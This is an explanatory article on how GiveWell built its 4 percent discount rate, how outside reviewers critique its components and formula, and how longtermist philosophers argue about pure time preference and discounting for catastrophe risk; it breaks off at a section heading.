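# GiveWell's 4 percent discount rate and how longtermists discount the future

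## What is GiveWell's 4 percent discount rate made of?

GiveWell is a charity evaluator that estimates how much good global health and poverty relief programs do per dollar and directs donors' money to the most cost-effective ones. It applies a 4 percent discount rate to the future income gains it expects from a program, which means it values a gain about 4 percent less for each year of delay.

Longtermists, who think effects on the far future are a main consideration in deciding what to do now, also discount future benefits. Neither GiveWell nor most longtermists treat well-being as less important just because it comes later. They differ over which benefits to discount, how far ahead to look and how likely a catastrophe is.

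The discount rate affects how GiveWell spends a large and growing budget. GiveWell committed $418 million in grants in 2025 and more than $400 million in the first half of 2026, and it expects the 2026 total to approach or pass $1 billion (GiveWell 2026). Cost-effectiveness analyses are the most important single input into these grants, although GiveWell calls the results extremely rough. Each analysis converts different outcomes into one unit of value. GiveWell assigns a value of 1 to doubling one person's consumption (the goods and services they use) for a year, and 134 to saving the life of a five-year-old (GiveWell 2025).

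### Discounting and the Ramsey equation

A discount rate, r, is the percentage by which a benefit counts for less with each year of delay. The discount factor, 1/(1+r)^t, is the fraction of its present value that a benefit has if it arrives t years from now. At 4 percent, a benefit one year away counts for 96 percent as much as the same benefit today, and a benefit ten years away counts for 68 percent as much.

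One reason to discount is that people may be richer later, and an extra dollar does less for a rich person than for a poor one. Economists use utility curvature, η (eta), to measure how fast extra consumption loses value as people grow richer. GiveWell treats the value of an extra dollar to someone who consumes c dollars a year as proportional to c^(−η). If η = 1 and a person's yearly consumption rises from $500 to $1,000, an extra dollar is worth half as much to them as before, and every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. With η = 1.59, the same rise makes an extra dollar worth about a third as much as before.

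The Ramsey equation, which goes back to a 1928 paper by the mathematician Frank Ramsey, turns this into a discount rate for units of consumption:

r = δ + ηg

Here g is the yearly growth rate of consumption. The term δ (delta) is pure time preference, which means giving well-being less weight only because it comes later. Many economists also include the risk of death or catastrophe in δ, but GiveWell keeps that risk separate.

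GiveWell commissioned *A review of GiveWell's discount rate* from the research organisation Rethink Priorities in 2023. The review, by Kudymowa and Hu, derives the equation by comparing an extra dollar now with an extra dollar in t years. If consumption grows at rate g, the later dollar is worth e^(−ηgt) times as much as the earlier one. Pure time preference multiplies this by e^(−δt). The product, e^(−(δ+ηg)t), is the discount factor, so the rate r is δ + ηg. If δ = 0, η = 1 and the person consuming $500 expects 3 percent growth, then r is 3 percent and an extra dollar next year is worth about 97 cents today.

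### Why the rate matters

Programs differ in how long people wait for the benefits. In deworming programs, schoolchildren take cheap pills against parasitic worms. GiveWell credits these programs mainly with helping children develop, and it models that benefit as higher income in adulthood. The Happier Lives Institute, a research group that compares charities by their effect on happiness, replicated the deworming model and found that GiveWell assumes the income gain starts eight years after treatment and stays constant for 40 years. At a 4 percent discount rate, those 40 years of gains are worth about as much as 15 years of undiscounted gains.

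Small changes in the rate therefore change the result. In a 2022 review, the charity analysts at SoGive calculated that raising the rate from 4 to 5 percent would lower deworming's cost-effectiveness from 13.5 to 11 times that of cash transfers. The Happier Lives Institute disputed the assumption that the gain stays constant. It calculated from the main Kenyan study that the gain shrinks by about 12 percent a year, which would cut the total by 60 percent before any discounting for time. GiveWell replied that the evidence for that pattern was weak and kept its own assumption.

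Insecticide-treated bed nets produce most of their benefits much sooner. GiveWell (2021) counts their effect mainly in lives saved, at a cost of roughly $5,500 each in its latest figures, and a net prevents those deaths in the few years it lasts. The discount rate still matters because children who avoid malaria may also earn more as adults. GiveWell's *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming*, published in December 2025, puts long-term income effects at 20 to 30 percent of the benefits across its four top charities, which no longer include deworming.

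The discount rate has little effect on the estimated value of cash transfers because most of their benefits come early. GiveDirectly, a nonprofit, sends one-off payments of about $1,000 to households in poor regions of Africa. In the model for Kenya in GiveWell's *GiveDirectly’s Cash for Poverty Relief Program* (2024), the transfer raises recipients' consumption by 43 percent in the first year, by 13 percent in the second and by 2 percent in the tenth. GiveWell counts the first year in full and discounts each later year at 4 percent. Discounting reduces the ten-year total by only about 7 percent, compared with more than 60 percent for deworming.

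### The five reasons GiveWell considered

GiveWell explains the 4 percent in a short internal document, *GiveWell discount rate 2020*, which it published with a note that the document had not gone through formal vetting. James Snowden did most of the research and Caitlin McGugan gave an independent view. They did what they call a shallow review of parts of the academic literature, and concluded that decision-makers should choose a rate that suits their own context. They then considered five reasons to discount, gave each a percentage and added them together.

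| Reason for discounting | Yearly rate | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Improving circumstances | 1.7% | Consumption growth of 3% and η = 1.59 |
| Temporal uncertainty | 1.4% | Judgement |
| Compounding non-monetary benefits | 0.9% | Discussion |
| Pure time preference of beneficiaries | 0% | Impatience is often involuntary |
| Pure time preference of donors | 0% | GiveWell does not have this preference |
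| Total | 4.0% | |

**Improving circumstances** is GiveWell's name for what economists call the wealth effect. People will be richer later, so a later gain will help them less. With the same inputs, the Ramsey equation would make this component 1.59 × 3 percent, or 4.77 percent. GiveWell's figure is much lower because it discounts percentage gains in consumption, while the Ramsey equation applies to gains in dollars. A 10 percent gain is more dollars for a richer person, which offsets much of the fall in the value of each dollar.

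The arithmetic is short. The value of a 1 percent gain is proportional to the person's consumption times the value of a dollar, which is c × c^(−1.59), or c^(−0.59). When consumption grows by 3 percent, that value changes by a factor of 1.03^(−0.59), or 0.983, and so falls by 1.7 percent. (Kudymowa and Hu later proposed a slightly different formula for this step.)

This component depends on η being above 1. If η were exactly 1, a percentage gain would be worth the same however rich people became, and the component would be zero. Snowden told Kudymowa and Hu by email that most of GiveWell's models assume η = 1 for convenience, but that his best guess was higher and he wanted the discount rate to reflect it.

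**Temporal uncertainty** is the chance that something unforeseen prevents an expected benefit from arriving. Snowden set it at 1.4 percent a year by judgement, citing major changes in economic structure, catastrophe and political instability as examples. A dewormed child might grow up to find that a war has destroyed the local economy, or that the work better schooling prepared her for no longer exists. Such events need not threaten humanity, or even a whole continent, so the figure covers far more than extinction risk. It excludes the chance that the beneficiary dies before receiving the full benefit, because GiveWell accounts for that elsewhere in its models. Taken as a yearly probability, 1.4 percent implies a chance of about 43 percent that some such event prevents a benefit due in 40 years. Snowden did not divide the figure among his examples, so it is hard to test against evidence on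 any one of them.

GiveWell sets **pure time preference** at zero for both beneficiaries and donors, but for different reasons. People often behave as if they would rather spend now than later. Snowden and McGugan did not defer to this because people also commonly use devices such as savings accounts to keep themselves from spending. Someone who locks money away is acting against her own impatience, which suggests that the impatience is not a considered preference that a charity ought to respect. The argument is reasonable but limited, since people also save to protect money from theft and to prepare for bad harvests. Some donors may want to see results soon, whatever the timing means to beneficiaries, but GiveWell says it does not have this preference. The 2020 document does not draw on philosophers' more general arguments for a zero rate.

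**Compounding non-monetary benefits** account for the last 0.9 percentage points. A household that receives money early may eat better and suffer less stress, which may help it earn more later. GiveWell's models do not capture these returns directly. If the money comes a year later, the household loses a year of them, so GiveWell discounts the later gain. This component alone makes a gain today count for 43 percent more than the same gain 40 years from now.

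The 2020 document's only explanation for the size of this component is "based on discussion". Snowden and McGugan explained its history in emails to Kudymowa and Hu in 2023. The component began at 1.9 percent, to reflect the returns that poor people could earn on capital if they had it sooner. Snowden came to think this argument weaker after seeing evidence that the gains from GiveDirectly's transfers fade over the long term, and he wanted to cut the component to zero. McGugan objected that other, unmeasured benefits might still compound, and that getting money early might help people avoid going short in bad months. They compromised on roughly half the original figure, though McGugan wrote that they remained "really uncertain about the quantitative value assigned to it".

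Snowden explained that this component is based on the idea of a poverty trap. A poor household may know of a good investment, such as a sewing machine or better food for its children, but have too little money to make it and no way to borrow more, so it stays poor. Cash now helps the household make such investments, which pay off later.

Evidence since 2020 has not settled whether this happens often enough to justify 0.9 percent. The studies that GiveWell reviewed for its report on GiveDirectly mostly suggest that the gains fade. In one Kenyan trial, recipients' spending was 22 percent higher than the comparison group's after nine months, but only 9 percent higher after three years, a difference that was no longer statistically significant. But in preliminary results from another Kenyan trial, recipients were still spending 12 percent more after five to seven years. GiveWell put little weight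 on these results because outsiders had not yet scrutinized them. It noted that an escape from a poverty trap could explain them, but that the wider research on cash transfers offers limited support for such traps. If the preliminary results hold up, they would support something close to the argument that Snowden had abandoned.

The two researchers also disagreed somewhat on the total. Snowden recommended 4 percent, while McGugan thought the rate should be 6 percent but accepted 4 percent as reasonable. The difference is large over the working life of a dewormed child, because a gain 40 years away keeps 21 percent of its value at 4 percent and only 10 percent at 6 percent. GiveWell called the rate an uncertain parameter on which it would be difficult to make further progress.

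### Why health gets a lower rate than income

The 4 percent rate applies to gains in consumption. In 2020 GiveWell did not discount the value of preventing deaths. Kudymowa and Hu report that by 2023 it was discounting health benefits, but only at the 1.4 percent for temporal uncertainty. This makes sense because a political collapse can cut short a health program's benefits just as it can wipe out a rise in wages, but a year of healthy life does not obviously lose value because the person living it has more money. The table shows what share of its value each type of benefit keeps after discounting.

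| Years of delay | Income gain, at 4% | Health gain, at 1.4% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| 20 | 0.46 | 0.76 |
| 40 | 0.21 | 0.57 |

After 40 years, the health benefit keeps nearly three times as much of its value as the income benefit. How GiveWell classifies a distant benefit can therefore matter as much as its estimate of the benefit's size.

Most global health researchers discount costs and health outcomes at the same rate. Kudymowa and Hu cite a 2019 survey in which 85 percent of the studies used 3 percent for both. Two older arguments support equal rates. Weinstein and Stason argued in 1977 that two health programs that differ only in their timing should receive equal priority, which requires the same rate for costs and health. Keeler and Cretin showed in 1983 that a lower rate for health seems to favor delaying a program forever. If we discount costs by 4 percent a year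 and health benefits by only 1.4 percent, each year of waiting improves the ratio of benefits to costs by about 2.6 percent.

Kudymowa and Hu find neither argument convincing. Both assume that the amount of consumption people would give up for a unit of health stays the same over time. If that amount rises as people grow richer, health should have a lower discount rate than consumption. They also point out that no country with separate rates has put off its health programs forever. The paradox hardly applies to GiveWell in any case, since its models rarely discount costs. But the case for a lower health rate depends on health becoming more valuable relative to consumption, and economists disagree about whether it does. Kudymowa and Hu describe the increase as fairly widely accepted, but they also quote a 2019 paper by John and colleagues that found neither empirical evidence nor a strong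 theoretical reason for it. There is a reasonable case for a lower health rate, but the specific figure of 1.4 percent is no better supported than the judgement that produced the temporal uncertainty figure.

GiveWell still uses the 4 percent rate. Its GiveDirectly report, updated in October 2025, lists that rate for future consumption gains, and The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 (brief) of "A review of GiveWell's discount rate"* (2026) also treats it as current. The current rate for health is less clear. The notes to GiveWell's 2025 blog post *Apples, Oranges, and Outcomes* confirm that GiveWell discounts future health benefits for uncertainty about the future, and that changes in consumption also enter the rate for long-term benefits, but they give no percentages. GiveWell appears to have published no new explanation of the 4 percent since the 2020 document. Its cost-effectiveness page, updated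 in September 2026, does not include one.

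## Does the 4 percent hold up under review?

Several outside researchers have reviewed the 4 percent rate since 2020. Most would keep it or raise it by less than one percentage point. They also point to two larger problems. GiveWell uses one value of utility curvature for discounting and another in the rest of its models, and it treats an uncertain rate as if it were known.

### The formula for percentage gains

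GiveWell worked out its 1.7 percent for improving circumstances in a spreadsheet, without a general formula. Kudymowa and Hu supplied one. For someone who consumes c, a small percentage gain adds well-being in proportion to c^(1−η), which is c^(−0.59) at GiveWell's η of 1.59. After a year of growth at rate g, consumption is e^g times as large, so the same percentage gain is worth e^(−(η−1)g) times as much as before. Pure time preference multiplies this by e^(−δ). The discount rate is therefore

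r = δ + (η−1)g

The Ramsey equation has ηg in place of (η−1)g, so the two rates differ by exactly g, or three points at 3 percent growth.

With GiveWell's inputs, the wealth effect is 0.59 × 3 percent, or 1.77 percent. GiveWell got 1.7 percent partly because of a small error that Kudymowa and Hu found in the spreadsheet. GiveWell calculated the rate as 1 − f, where f is the discount factor, but f equals 1/(1+r), so the rate r is 1/f − 1. Correcting this raises the result from 1.73 to 1.76 percent, which rounds to 1.8 instead of 1.7.

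The right rate depends on the unit an analyst uses to count benefits. In the table, temporal uncertainty and compounding benefits together add 2.3 percentage points to every row.

| Unit of benefit | Wealth effect | Total rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dollars of consumption | ηg = 4.77% | 7.1% |
| Percentage gains in consumption | (η−1)g = 1.77% | 4.1% |
| Well-being | None | 2.3% |

The same assumptions thus give a rate of about 4 percent on percentage gains and 7.1 percent on dollars. SoGive tested the difference in GiveWell's spreadsheet, which compares a 10 percent rise in consumption, from 500 to 550, in two successive years. When SoGive replaced this with a fixed gain of 50 in each year, the wealth effect rose from 1.7 to 4.4 percent.

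SoGive noted that a cash transfer is more naturally treated as a fixed number of dollars. Nobody knows exactly how deworming raises incomes, but its effect could plausibly be proportional to what a person would otherwise earn. The rate matters far more for deworming than for cash, so SoGive thought one could argue that the method should be chosen based on deworming. It tentatively sided with GiveWell's method, which it found intuitive, but thought it unwise to assume without further research that the method is correct.

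### What the reviewers would change

Kudymowa and Hu reviewed GiveWell's approach in June and July 2023 and consulted 15 experts and stakeholders. They looked for compelling reasons to change the approach and did not try to build a rate from scratch. When they recommend keeping a figure, they often mean only that they found no strong reason to change it.

Kudymowa and Hu's main change was to consumption growth, which GiveWell had estimated at 3 percent from past figures. They combined forecasts from the International Monetary Fund, Goldman Sachs and the United Nations for sub-Saharan Africa and South Asia, and got 3.3 percent a year from 2026 to 2066. This raises the wealth effect to about 2.0 percent and the total to 4.3 percent. They expect growth to slow, and advised GiveWell to revisit the figure in 2028.

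The growth forecast for the two regions combined is lower than the forecast for either region alone. Kudymowa and Hu could not explain this and did not rule out an error. One possible cause is a shift in population toward the poorer region, which would slow growth in the combined average income even if incomes within each region were growing faster. If so, the 3.3 percent growth estimate understates how much richer a typical recipient will become, and the wealth effect should be somewhat higher.

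Kudymowa and Hu advised keeping 1.4 percent for temporal uncertainty and 0.9 percent for compounding benefits, which together make up more than half of the rate, but they had low confidence in this advice. They did little work on temporal uncertainty and thought about the case for the compounding component for only about ten minutes. Their review is therefore a much better test of the formula and the growth rate than of the total.

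SoGive recommended 4.8 percent in its 2022 review, but called its impressions "highly non-resilient", meaning that further work could easily change them. It raised temporal uncertainty from 1.4 to 2.3 percent by adding up rough yearly chances of war, pandemics and other disasters that would wipe out a program's benefits. It subtracted 0.1 percentage points because the rate is uncertain. SoGive found that GiveWell had put temporal uncertainty at about 0.5 percent in 2018, likewise by intuition. The three judgements of temporal uncertainty range from 0.5 to 2.3 percent, a much wider spread than the gap between 4.0 and 4.3 percent.

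In January 2026 The Unjournal, which organizes public evaluations of research, published three evaluations of the Rethink Priorities review. *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* (Kuruc, Jamison and colleagues, 2026) reports that the evaluators generally approved of the review's coverage of the literature and agreed with zero pure time preference. They disagreed with its treatment of utility curvature and health benefits. One evaluator supported the move to 4.3 percent while noting "enormous uncertainty" about the inputs.

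*Evaluation 2 of "A review of GiveWell's discount rate"* (2026) says the choice between 4.0 and 4.3 percent hardly matters. GiveWell compares programs across regions, and the right rates for different regions probably differ by at least 0.3 points. In the formula, with η = 1.59, a difference in growth of half a percentage point a year is enough to put two regions' rates more than 0.3 points apart.

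### One curvature for discounting, another for everything else

GiveWell values every doubling of consumption equally in its models, which fits η = 1, but its 1.7 percent for improving circumstances comes from η = 1.59. Kudymowa and Hu argue that GiveWell should choose one value, and that using both risks discounting future gains too heavily. With η = 1 throughout, the 1.7 percent wealth effect disappears and the total rate falls to 2.3 percent.

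Founders Pledge, which recommends charities to donors, uses the same 4 percent rate and has the same problem. One of its researchers, Nico, illustrated the problem in *We should value income doublings equally across time and place (Founders Pledge)* using GiveWell's model of Unlimit Health, a deworming charity that works in Madagascar and Côte d'Ivoire. Average income per person is about $500 a year in Madagascar and $2,500 in Côte d'Ivoire.

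At 3 percent growth, someone in Madagascar who starts at $500 will have about $2,000 after 47 years. The wealth effect then cuts the value of doubling that person's income to 44 percent of its value today. It makes no such cut to the value of doubling the income of someone in Côte d'Ivoire who already has $2,500. GiveWell would therefore value doubling the income of the person with $2,500 today more than twice as highly as doubling the income of the person who will have $2,000 in 47 years, even though its only reason for this part of the discount is that richer people gain less.

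Snowden's emails to Kudymowa and Hu show that the mismatch was deliberate. Counting all doublings equally lets GiveWell compare programs without knowing each recipient's income. Karthik, a GiveWell employee commenting on Nico's post in a personal capacity, argued that η = 1 overstates the value of gains to people who have become richer, and that the higher η in the discount rate is a practical fix. Karthik added that the mismatch does not always favor richer people, since other comparisons give the opposite ranking.

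The defence works best if recipients of different programs have similar incomes today. GiveWell sets its benchmark by the value of cash to someone living on $2.15 a day, and considers that income broadly representative of many people its programs reach. National averages may also exaggerate the income difference between recipients in Madagascar and Côte d'Ivoire. If η is 1.59, the discount rate treats growth correctly and the comparison between countries is wrong. If η is 1, the comparison is correct and the discount rate is 1.7 points too high. We can't tell from the inconsistency alone which figure GiveWell should change.

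If GiveWell used a higher η everywhere, it would need income data for every program and would probably direct more money to the poorest places. Nico calculated that at η = 1.87, doubling an average income in Malawi would be worth 3.4 times as much as doubling one in Kenya and 75 times as much as doubling one in the United States.

GiveWell might also have to rethink how it weighs health against income. Karthik pointed out that if a year of life gives everyone the same well-being, the amount a person would pay for it rises in proportion to c^η. A higher η therefore widens the gap between what rich and poor people would pay, and a charity that valued lives by those amounts would favor saving richer people. Nico replied that charities can compare the well-being from an extra year without converting it into money, but the two did not settle the question.

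Nico gets η = 1.87 by treating the 0.9 percent for compounding benefits as more curvature. The argument is that compounding benefits come from escaping a poverty trap, so they must shrink as people grow richer. The 1.7 and 0.9 percent together make 2.6 percent, which at 3 percent growth implies η = 1.87. Using η = 1 everywhere would then leave only the 1.4 percent for temporal uncertainty.

Nico, who was unsure of this reading, argues that delaying a program would not by itself lose any years of compounding, because the program would reach new recipients of the same age. One reason to doubt this reading is that GiveWell also uses the rate to compare gains in different years of one person's life. Money that person receives at 20 has longer to compound than money received at 40, whatever happens to average incomes.

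None of the reviews settles the value of η. Kudymowa and Hu left it out of their scope. SoGive found 1.59 reasonable based on published estimates. A charity researcher who replied to Nico uses 1.26, which comes from surveys of well-being. At 3 percent growth, that value would lower GiveWell's total to about 3.1 percent. Each change of 0.1 in η moves the total by 0.3 percentage points, as much as all of Kudymowa and Hu's recommended changes combined.

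### How much the rate matters for deworming

The table shows what different rates do to the estimated value of deworming, given the 40 years of constant income gains that GiveWell assumes.

| Rate | Reason for using it | Value of income gains (4% = 100) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.4% | η = 1, with compounding treated as curvature | 184 |
| 2.3% | η = 1 | 147 |
| 4.0% | GiveWell's rate | 100 |
| 4.3% | Faster growth and corrected formula | 94 |
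| 4.8% | Higher temporal uncertainty | 84 |
| 6.0% | McGugan's preferred rate | 67 |
| 10.0% | Common among development bodies | 33 |

Results from GiveWell's full model are similar. SoGive found that a 10 percent rate would cut the cost-effectiveness of the deworming charities by 64 to 68 percent, and Nico found that a 1.4 percent rate would raise Unlimit Health's rating from 12.1 to 23.2. Other programs are much less sensitive to the rate. In SoGive's test, raising it from 4 to 5 percent lowered cost-effectiveness by 17 to 19 percent for deworming, 5 percent for the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets, and 2 percent for GiveDirectly.

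The choice between 4.0 and 4.3 percent can matter for a program close to GiveWell's funding bar, which has been six times the benchmark since at least May 2026. A deworming program at 6.3 times the benchmark would drop to 5.9 at the higher rate. However, GiveWell does not decide on these numbers alone. When a donor asked about a 10 percent rate, GiveWell staff replied that they did not expect it to change its top charity recommendations.

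According to Devex's *GiveWell drops four deworming programs. Are the worm wars back?*, GiveWell took deworming off its list of top charities because it was too uncertain about the impact, although it still estimated that the programs were highly cost-effective. The discount rate may matter more again if GiveWell funds more programs that aim to raise incomes. In late 2025 it began looking more closely at cash transfers, small loans, and "graduation" programs, which give very poor households assets and training. GiveWell's *How We're Searching for the Best Ways to Help in 2026* (2026) includes plans for this work but not for a review of the discount rate.

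### Comparing GiveWell with other organizations

Cost-benefit analyses usually discount amounts of money, for which GiveWell's assumptions imply a rate of 7.1 percent rather than 4 percent. SoGive lists rates of 10 to 12 percent at the World Bank and 10 percent at J-PAL, a research center that studies anti-poverty programs. Measured in money, GiveWell's rate is about three points below a 10 percent rate instead of six. Kuruc and colleagues report this as a significant criticism of the Rethink Priorities review, because the choice of unit materially affects comparisons between organizations.

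Part of the remaining gap arises because J-PAL and many governments of poorer countries base their rates on what the same money could earn in private investment. Taxes and other market distortions usually make that return higher than a rate based on people's preferences over time. Kudymowa and Hu think GiveWell is right to avoid this method, because money it withholds from one charity would probably go to another charity rather than to private investors, but they still consider it a reasonable alternative.

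The unit also changes the comparison with rich countries. The UK Treasury discounts money at 3.5 percent, which is about half of GiveWell's equivalent rate for money, 7.1 percent, even though it is close to the 4 percent figure. Slower growth in rich countries is one reason to expect a lower rate there. For health, GiveWell's 1.4 percent is close to the Treasury's 1.5 percent and about half the 3 percent that is standard in global health research.

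Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, is a closer comparison because it also counts percentage gains. It told Kudymowa and Hu in 2023 that it values a 10 percent rise in income equally at any income level. This implies η = 1, so its discount rate for percentage gains includes no wealth effect. It had no consistent discounting policy, but the practice it described would give distant income gains much more weight than GiveWell does.

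Agreement with GiveWell's figure is weak evidence that it is right, since some organizations copy it. Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps start new charities, told Kudymowa and Hu that it defers to GiveWell's 4 percent in all cases. Under GiveWell's own assumptions, a charity that applied the 4 percent to gains in dollars would discount them by about three percentage points too little.

### Why one rate undervalues distant benefits

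GiveWell calls its rate uncertain but calculates with a single number. Suppose the true rate is equally likely to be 2 or 6 percent. The average rate is 4 percent, but we need to average the discount factors to find the expected value of a future benefit.

| Years of delay | Factor at 2% | Factor at 6% | Average factor | Factor at 4% | Single rate that gives the average factor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
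| 10 | 0.820 | 0.558 | 0.689 | 0.676 | 3.8% |
| 40 | 0.453 | 0.097 | 0.275 | 0.208 | 3.3% |
| 100 | 0.138 | 0.003 | 0.070 | 0.020 | 2.7% |

A benefit 40 years away is worth about a third more under this uncertainty than if the rate were certain to be 4 percent. Compared with its value at 4 percent, it loses 0.111 per unit of benefit if the rate turns out to be 6 percent and gains 0.245 if the rate turns out to be 2 percent. As the delay grows, the value at 6 percent shrinks to almost nothing, and the 2 percent rate accounts for nearly all of the average, reaching 98 percent at 100 years. The equivalent single rate therefore falls toward 2 percent.

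If the discount rate is equally likely to be 2 or 6 percent, the income gains from deworming are worth about 12 percent more on average than at 4 percent. SoGive made a smaller adjustment, of 0.1 points, because it expected only a modest effect over a few decades. Kudymowa and Hu did not examine the issue. In a comment on the forum version of the review, one of the Rethink Priorities authors said they had agreed with GiveWell to leave it out of scope, but acknowledged that a reader's arguments for using a range of rates were valid.

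The effect depends on the uncertainty being persistent. If the rate were 2 or 6 percent at random each year, high and low years would mostly cancel out, and the average 40-year discount factor would be 0.211, almost the same as at 4 percent. Much of the uncertainty in GiveWell's rate seems persistent, because we do not know the long-run growth rate or the right value of η, and a wrong estimate of either would affect every year.

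Averaging can also produce a rate above 4 percent. The result is below the average of the candidate rates, so it depends on which candidates we include. Giving equal weight to Snowden's 4 percent and McGugan's 6 percent produces an average 40-year discount factor of 0.153, equivalent to a single rate of 4.8 percent.

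## Why do longtermists reject pure time preference, and what do they discount for?

A change of one percentage point in the discount rate matters somewhat for deworming, but over thousands of years it determines whether the future has any real weight. In *Robust Longterm Comparisons*, the philosopher Ord imagines a yearly harm that starts in 500 years and continues for a billion years. If pure time preference, δ, is 1 percent, the billion years of harm is less bad than one year of the same harm today.

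At a pure time preference rate (δ) of 1 percent, a harm that starts now and never ends counts as much as 100 undiscounted years of it. Delaying the start by 500 years multiplies that by e^(−5), or 0.0067, leaving 0.67 of a year. At δ = 0, the same harm counts for a billion years. Ord writes that philosophers almost uniformly set δ to zero, while economists more often use a rate such as 1 percent.

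### Arguments for a zero rate

In *Discounting for climate change*, the philosopher Greaves gives three arguments for setting δ, the rate of pure time preference, to zero. The basic one is impartiality. Curing a headache does the same good in any year if the person and circumstances are the same, so the date is no reason to value the cure less. Frank Ramsey, whose equation includes δ, was among the early economists who took this view.

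The second argument, from the economist Tyler Cowen, starts from the principle that an outcome is better if it is better for someone and worse for no one. Suppose Sarah could live in this century or the next. Her life would go slightly better in the next, and everyone else would fare the same either way. It is then better for her to live later, but a positive δ can rank that outcome lower. With δ at 1 percent, a life 100 years later would need 2.7 times as much well-being to count equally.

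The third argument is that if δ also applies to the past, deaths long ago were worse than deaths today. At a rate of a little over 0.6 percent, the well-being of Tutankhamun, who lived 3,300 years ago, would count a billion times as much as ours. Giving What We Can, a group that encourages people to give to charity, used this comparison in the title of a 2013 post, *Was Tutankhamun a billion times more important than you?* The post summarizes a report, written with Ord, which argued that discounting suits financial assets but not gains in health and welfare.

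If δ applies only to the future, people's judgements change as time passes. In Greaves's example, Ben enjoys every doughnut equally but values future ones 60 percent less for each day of delay. On Monday he chooses one doughnut on Tuesday over two on Wednesday, because the second doughnut does not make up for the extra day's discount. By Wednesday both days count equally for him and he regrets the choice, as he could have predicted on Monday. Greaves calls this a mild inconsistency, because Ben never tries to reverse his plan while he still can.

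### Does a zero rate demand too much saving?

The economist Kenneth Arrow objected that δ = 0 asks too much of people alive now. An investment can benefit every later generation, so anyone who gives every generation equal weight has reason to keep cutting consumption today. Kudymowa and Hu report Arrow's result that people should save 67 percent of their income if utility curvature, η, is 1.5. The economist William Nordhaus called similar results "completely absurd", because a society would give up much of its income to raise far-future incomes by a tiny fraction. Greaves notes that the objection is stronger here than as an objection to giving to the poor, because the future people who gain will probably be richer than those who sacrifice.

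Kudymowa and Hu reply that such extreme results arise only if there is also no discount for uncertainty. They give no figures, but a simple growth model can test this. If capital earns a fixed return i, δ is zero and a disaster that ends everything has a yearly chance h, the best share of income to save is (i − h)/(ηi). With η = 1.5 and no hazard, this gives Arrow's 67 percent. With a 5 percent return, GiveWell's 1.4 percent for temporal uncertainty lowers the share to 48 percent, but a hazard of 0.1 percent lowers it only to 65 percent. The reply is therefore a much stronger defense for GiveWell than for longtermists, who usually assume a smaller hazard.

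Greaves lists other replies available to longtermists. A higher η lowers the savings rate, to 33 percent at η = 3 in the same model. Faster technical progress also reduces how much people ought to save. And someone can value future well-being as much as present well-being without believing that people must always do whatever produces the most value. Parents, for example, may put their own children first without thinking that other children matter less.

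A more technical objection is that the undiscounted value of an endless future can be infinite, which leaves no way to tell which plan is best. The economist Partha Dasgupta answered that any positive rate, however small, solves this. Greaves gives the example of 10^(−100) percent, a rate that would make no practical difference.

### Partiality toward nearer generations

In *‘The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿’?*, Mogensen (2019) considers whether people may give nearer generations more weight because those generations are more closely related to them. Mogensen told Kudymowa and Hu that this "discounting for kinship" is plausible enough to justify some extra concern for nearer generations in some contexts. But people have different descendants, so the argument doesn't support a single rate for everyone, and Mogensen doubted that it would apply to a charity evaluator's decisions. The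 rate would also have to fall over time, and the discount factor would level off above zero.

Lloyd (2021), in *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations*, goes further and argues that nearness in time always strengthens some duties, including the duty to save lives. Lloyd imagines someone trapped in a bunker who can stop only one of two missiles. One will kill 5,000 people in five days, and the other 6,000 people in 70 years. Many people Lloyd asked would stop the first. At a constant rate, that choice implies a δ of at least 0.26 percent.

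Lloyd compares this duty to the special obligations that many philosophers think we have to friends and family. People who live at about the same time can still influence many of the same events, and Lloyd suggests that this shared responsibility is also a morally important relationship. It is unclear why this relationship should matter as much as friendship, and Lloyd does not offer a full theory of which relationships create such duties.

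Surveys partly support Lloyd. In a 2003 study by Shane Frederick, 64 percent of respondents said that a death from pollution in 100 years was as bad as one next year. But when Frederick asked how many lives a program would have to save in 100 years to match 100 lives saved this year, the median answer was 324, which implies a rate of about 1.2 percent. Some respondents may simply have doubted that the later lives would be saved.

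Even Lloyd rejects a constant rate, because any constant positive rate makes saving one person today better than saving a billion people sufficiently far in the future. At 1 percent, this happens after about 2,100 years. Lloyd finds this extremely implausible and concludes that the discount factor must level off above zero.

Longtermism may still hold if the discount factor levels off. Greaves and the philosopher William MacAskill estimate that the expected number of future people is at least a quadrillion, or about 100,000 for each person alive today. If the discount factor never fell below 1 percent, those people would still count for 1,000 times as much as everyone alive now.

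### What experts recommend

Moritz Drupp and colleagues surveyed more than 200 experts on discounting for a 2018 paper. Kudymowa and Hu report that the most common recommendation for δ was zero, chosen by 38 percent of respondents. The median was 0.5 percent and the mean 1.1 percent. Some respondents probably included extinction risk in their answers, so the survey may overstate support for pure time preference in the narrow sense.

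Applying the median answer, a pure time preference (δ) of 0.5 percent, would change little over GiveWell's usual horizons. At that rate, a benefit keeps 82 percent of its value after 40 years but less than 1 percent after 1,000 years. GiveWell sets δ at zero, as most longtermists do, so the disagreement between GiveWell and longtermists must come from the other parts of the discount rate.

### Which parts of GiveWell's rate apply to the far future?

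The largest part of GiveWell's 4 percent discount rate accounts for improving circumstances, which are not a reason to discount humanity's survival. In *The Precipice* (2020), a book about threats to humanity's future, Ord argues that having a future at all does not matter less to people who are better off, as an extra sum of money does.

Compounding non-monetary benefits are no reason to discount help for future people either. A person born in the year 3000 could not have received that help today and built on it since. If helping people now also helps their descendants, that is an extra benefit to count, but it is no reason to count the descendants for less.

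Ord does discount for uncertainty, but only for the catastrophe rate, the yearly chance that humanity loses its future. GiveWell's 1.4 percent for temporal uncertainty is much broader, since it includes events that humanity would survive.

| Yearly rate | Discount factor after 100 years | Discount factor after 1,000 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4% | 0.02 | 9 × 10^(−18) |
| 1.4% | 0.25 | 0.0000009 |
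| 0.1% | 0.90 | 0.37 |

Suppose 8 billion people are alive 1,000 years from now. At an annual discount rate of 0.1 percent, their well-being counts for as much as that of 2.9 billion people today. At 1.4 percent, it counts for as much as that of about 7,300 people, and at 4 percent, for less than a ten-millionth of one person. GiveWell did not design its 4 percent rate for calculations like this.

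Longtermists may still have reason to use a rate like 1.4 percent, because the effects of an action can wear off. A treaty signed today could collapse within decades, and an estimate of its value should allow for that. But the benefit of preventing extinction lasts as long as humanity survives.

### How high is the catastrophe rate?

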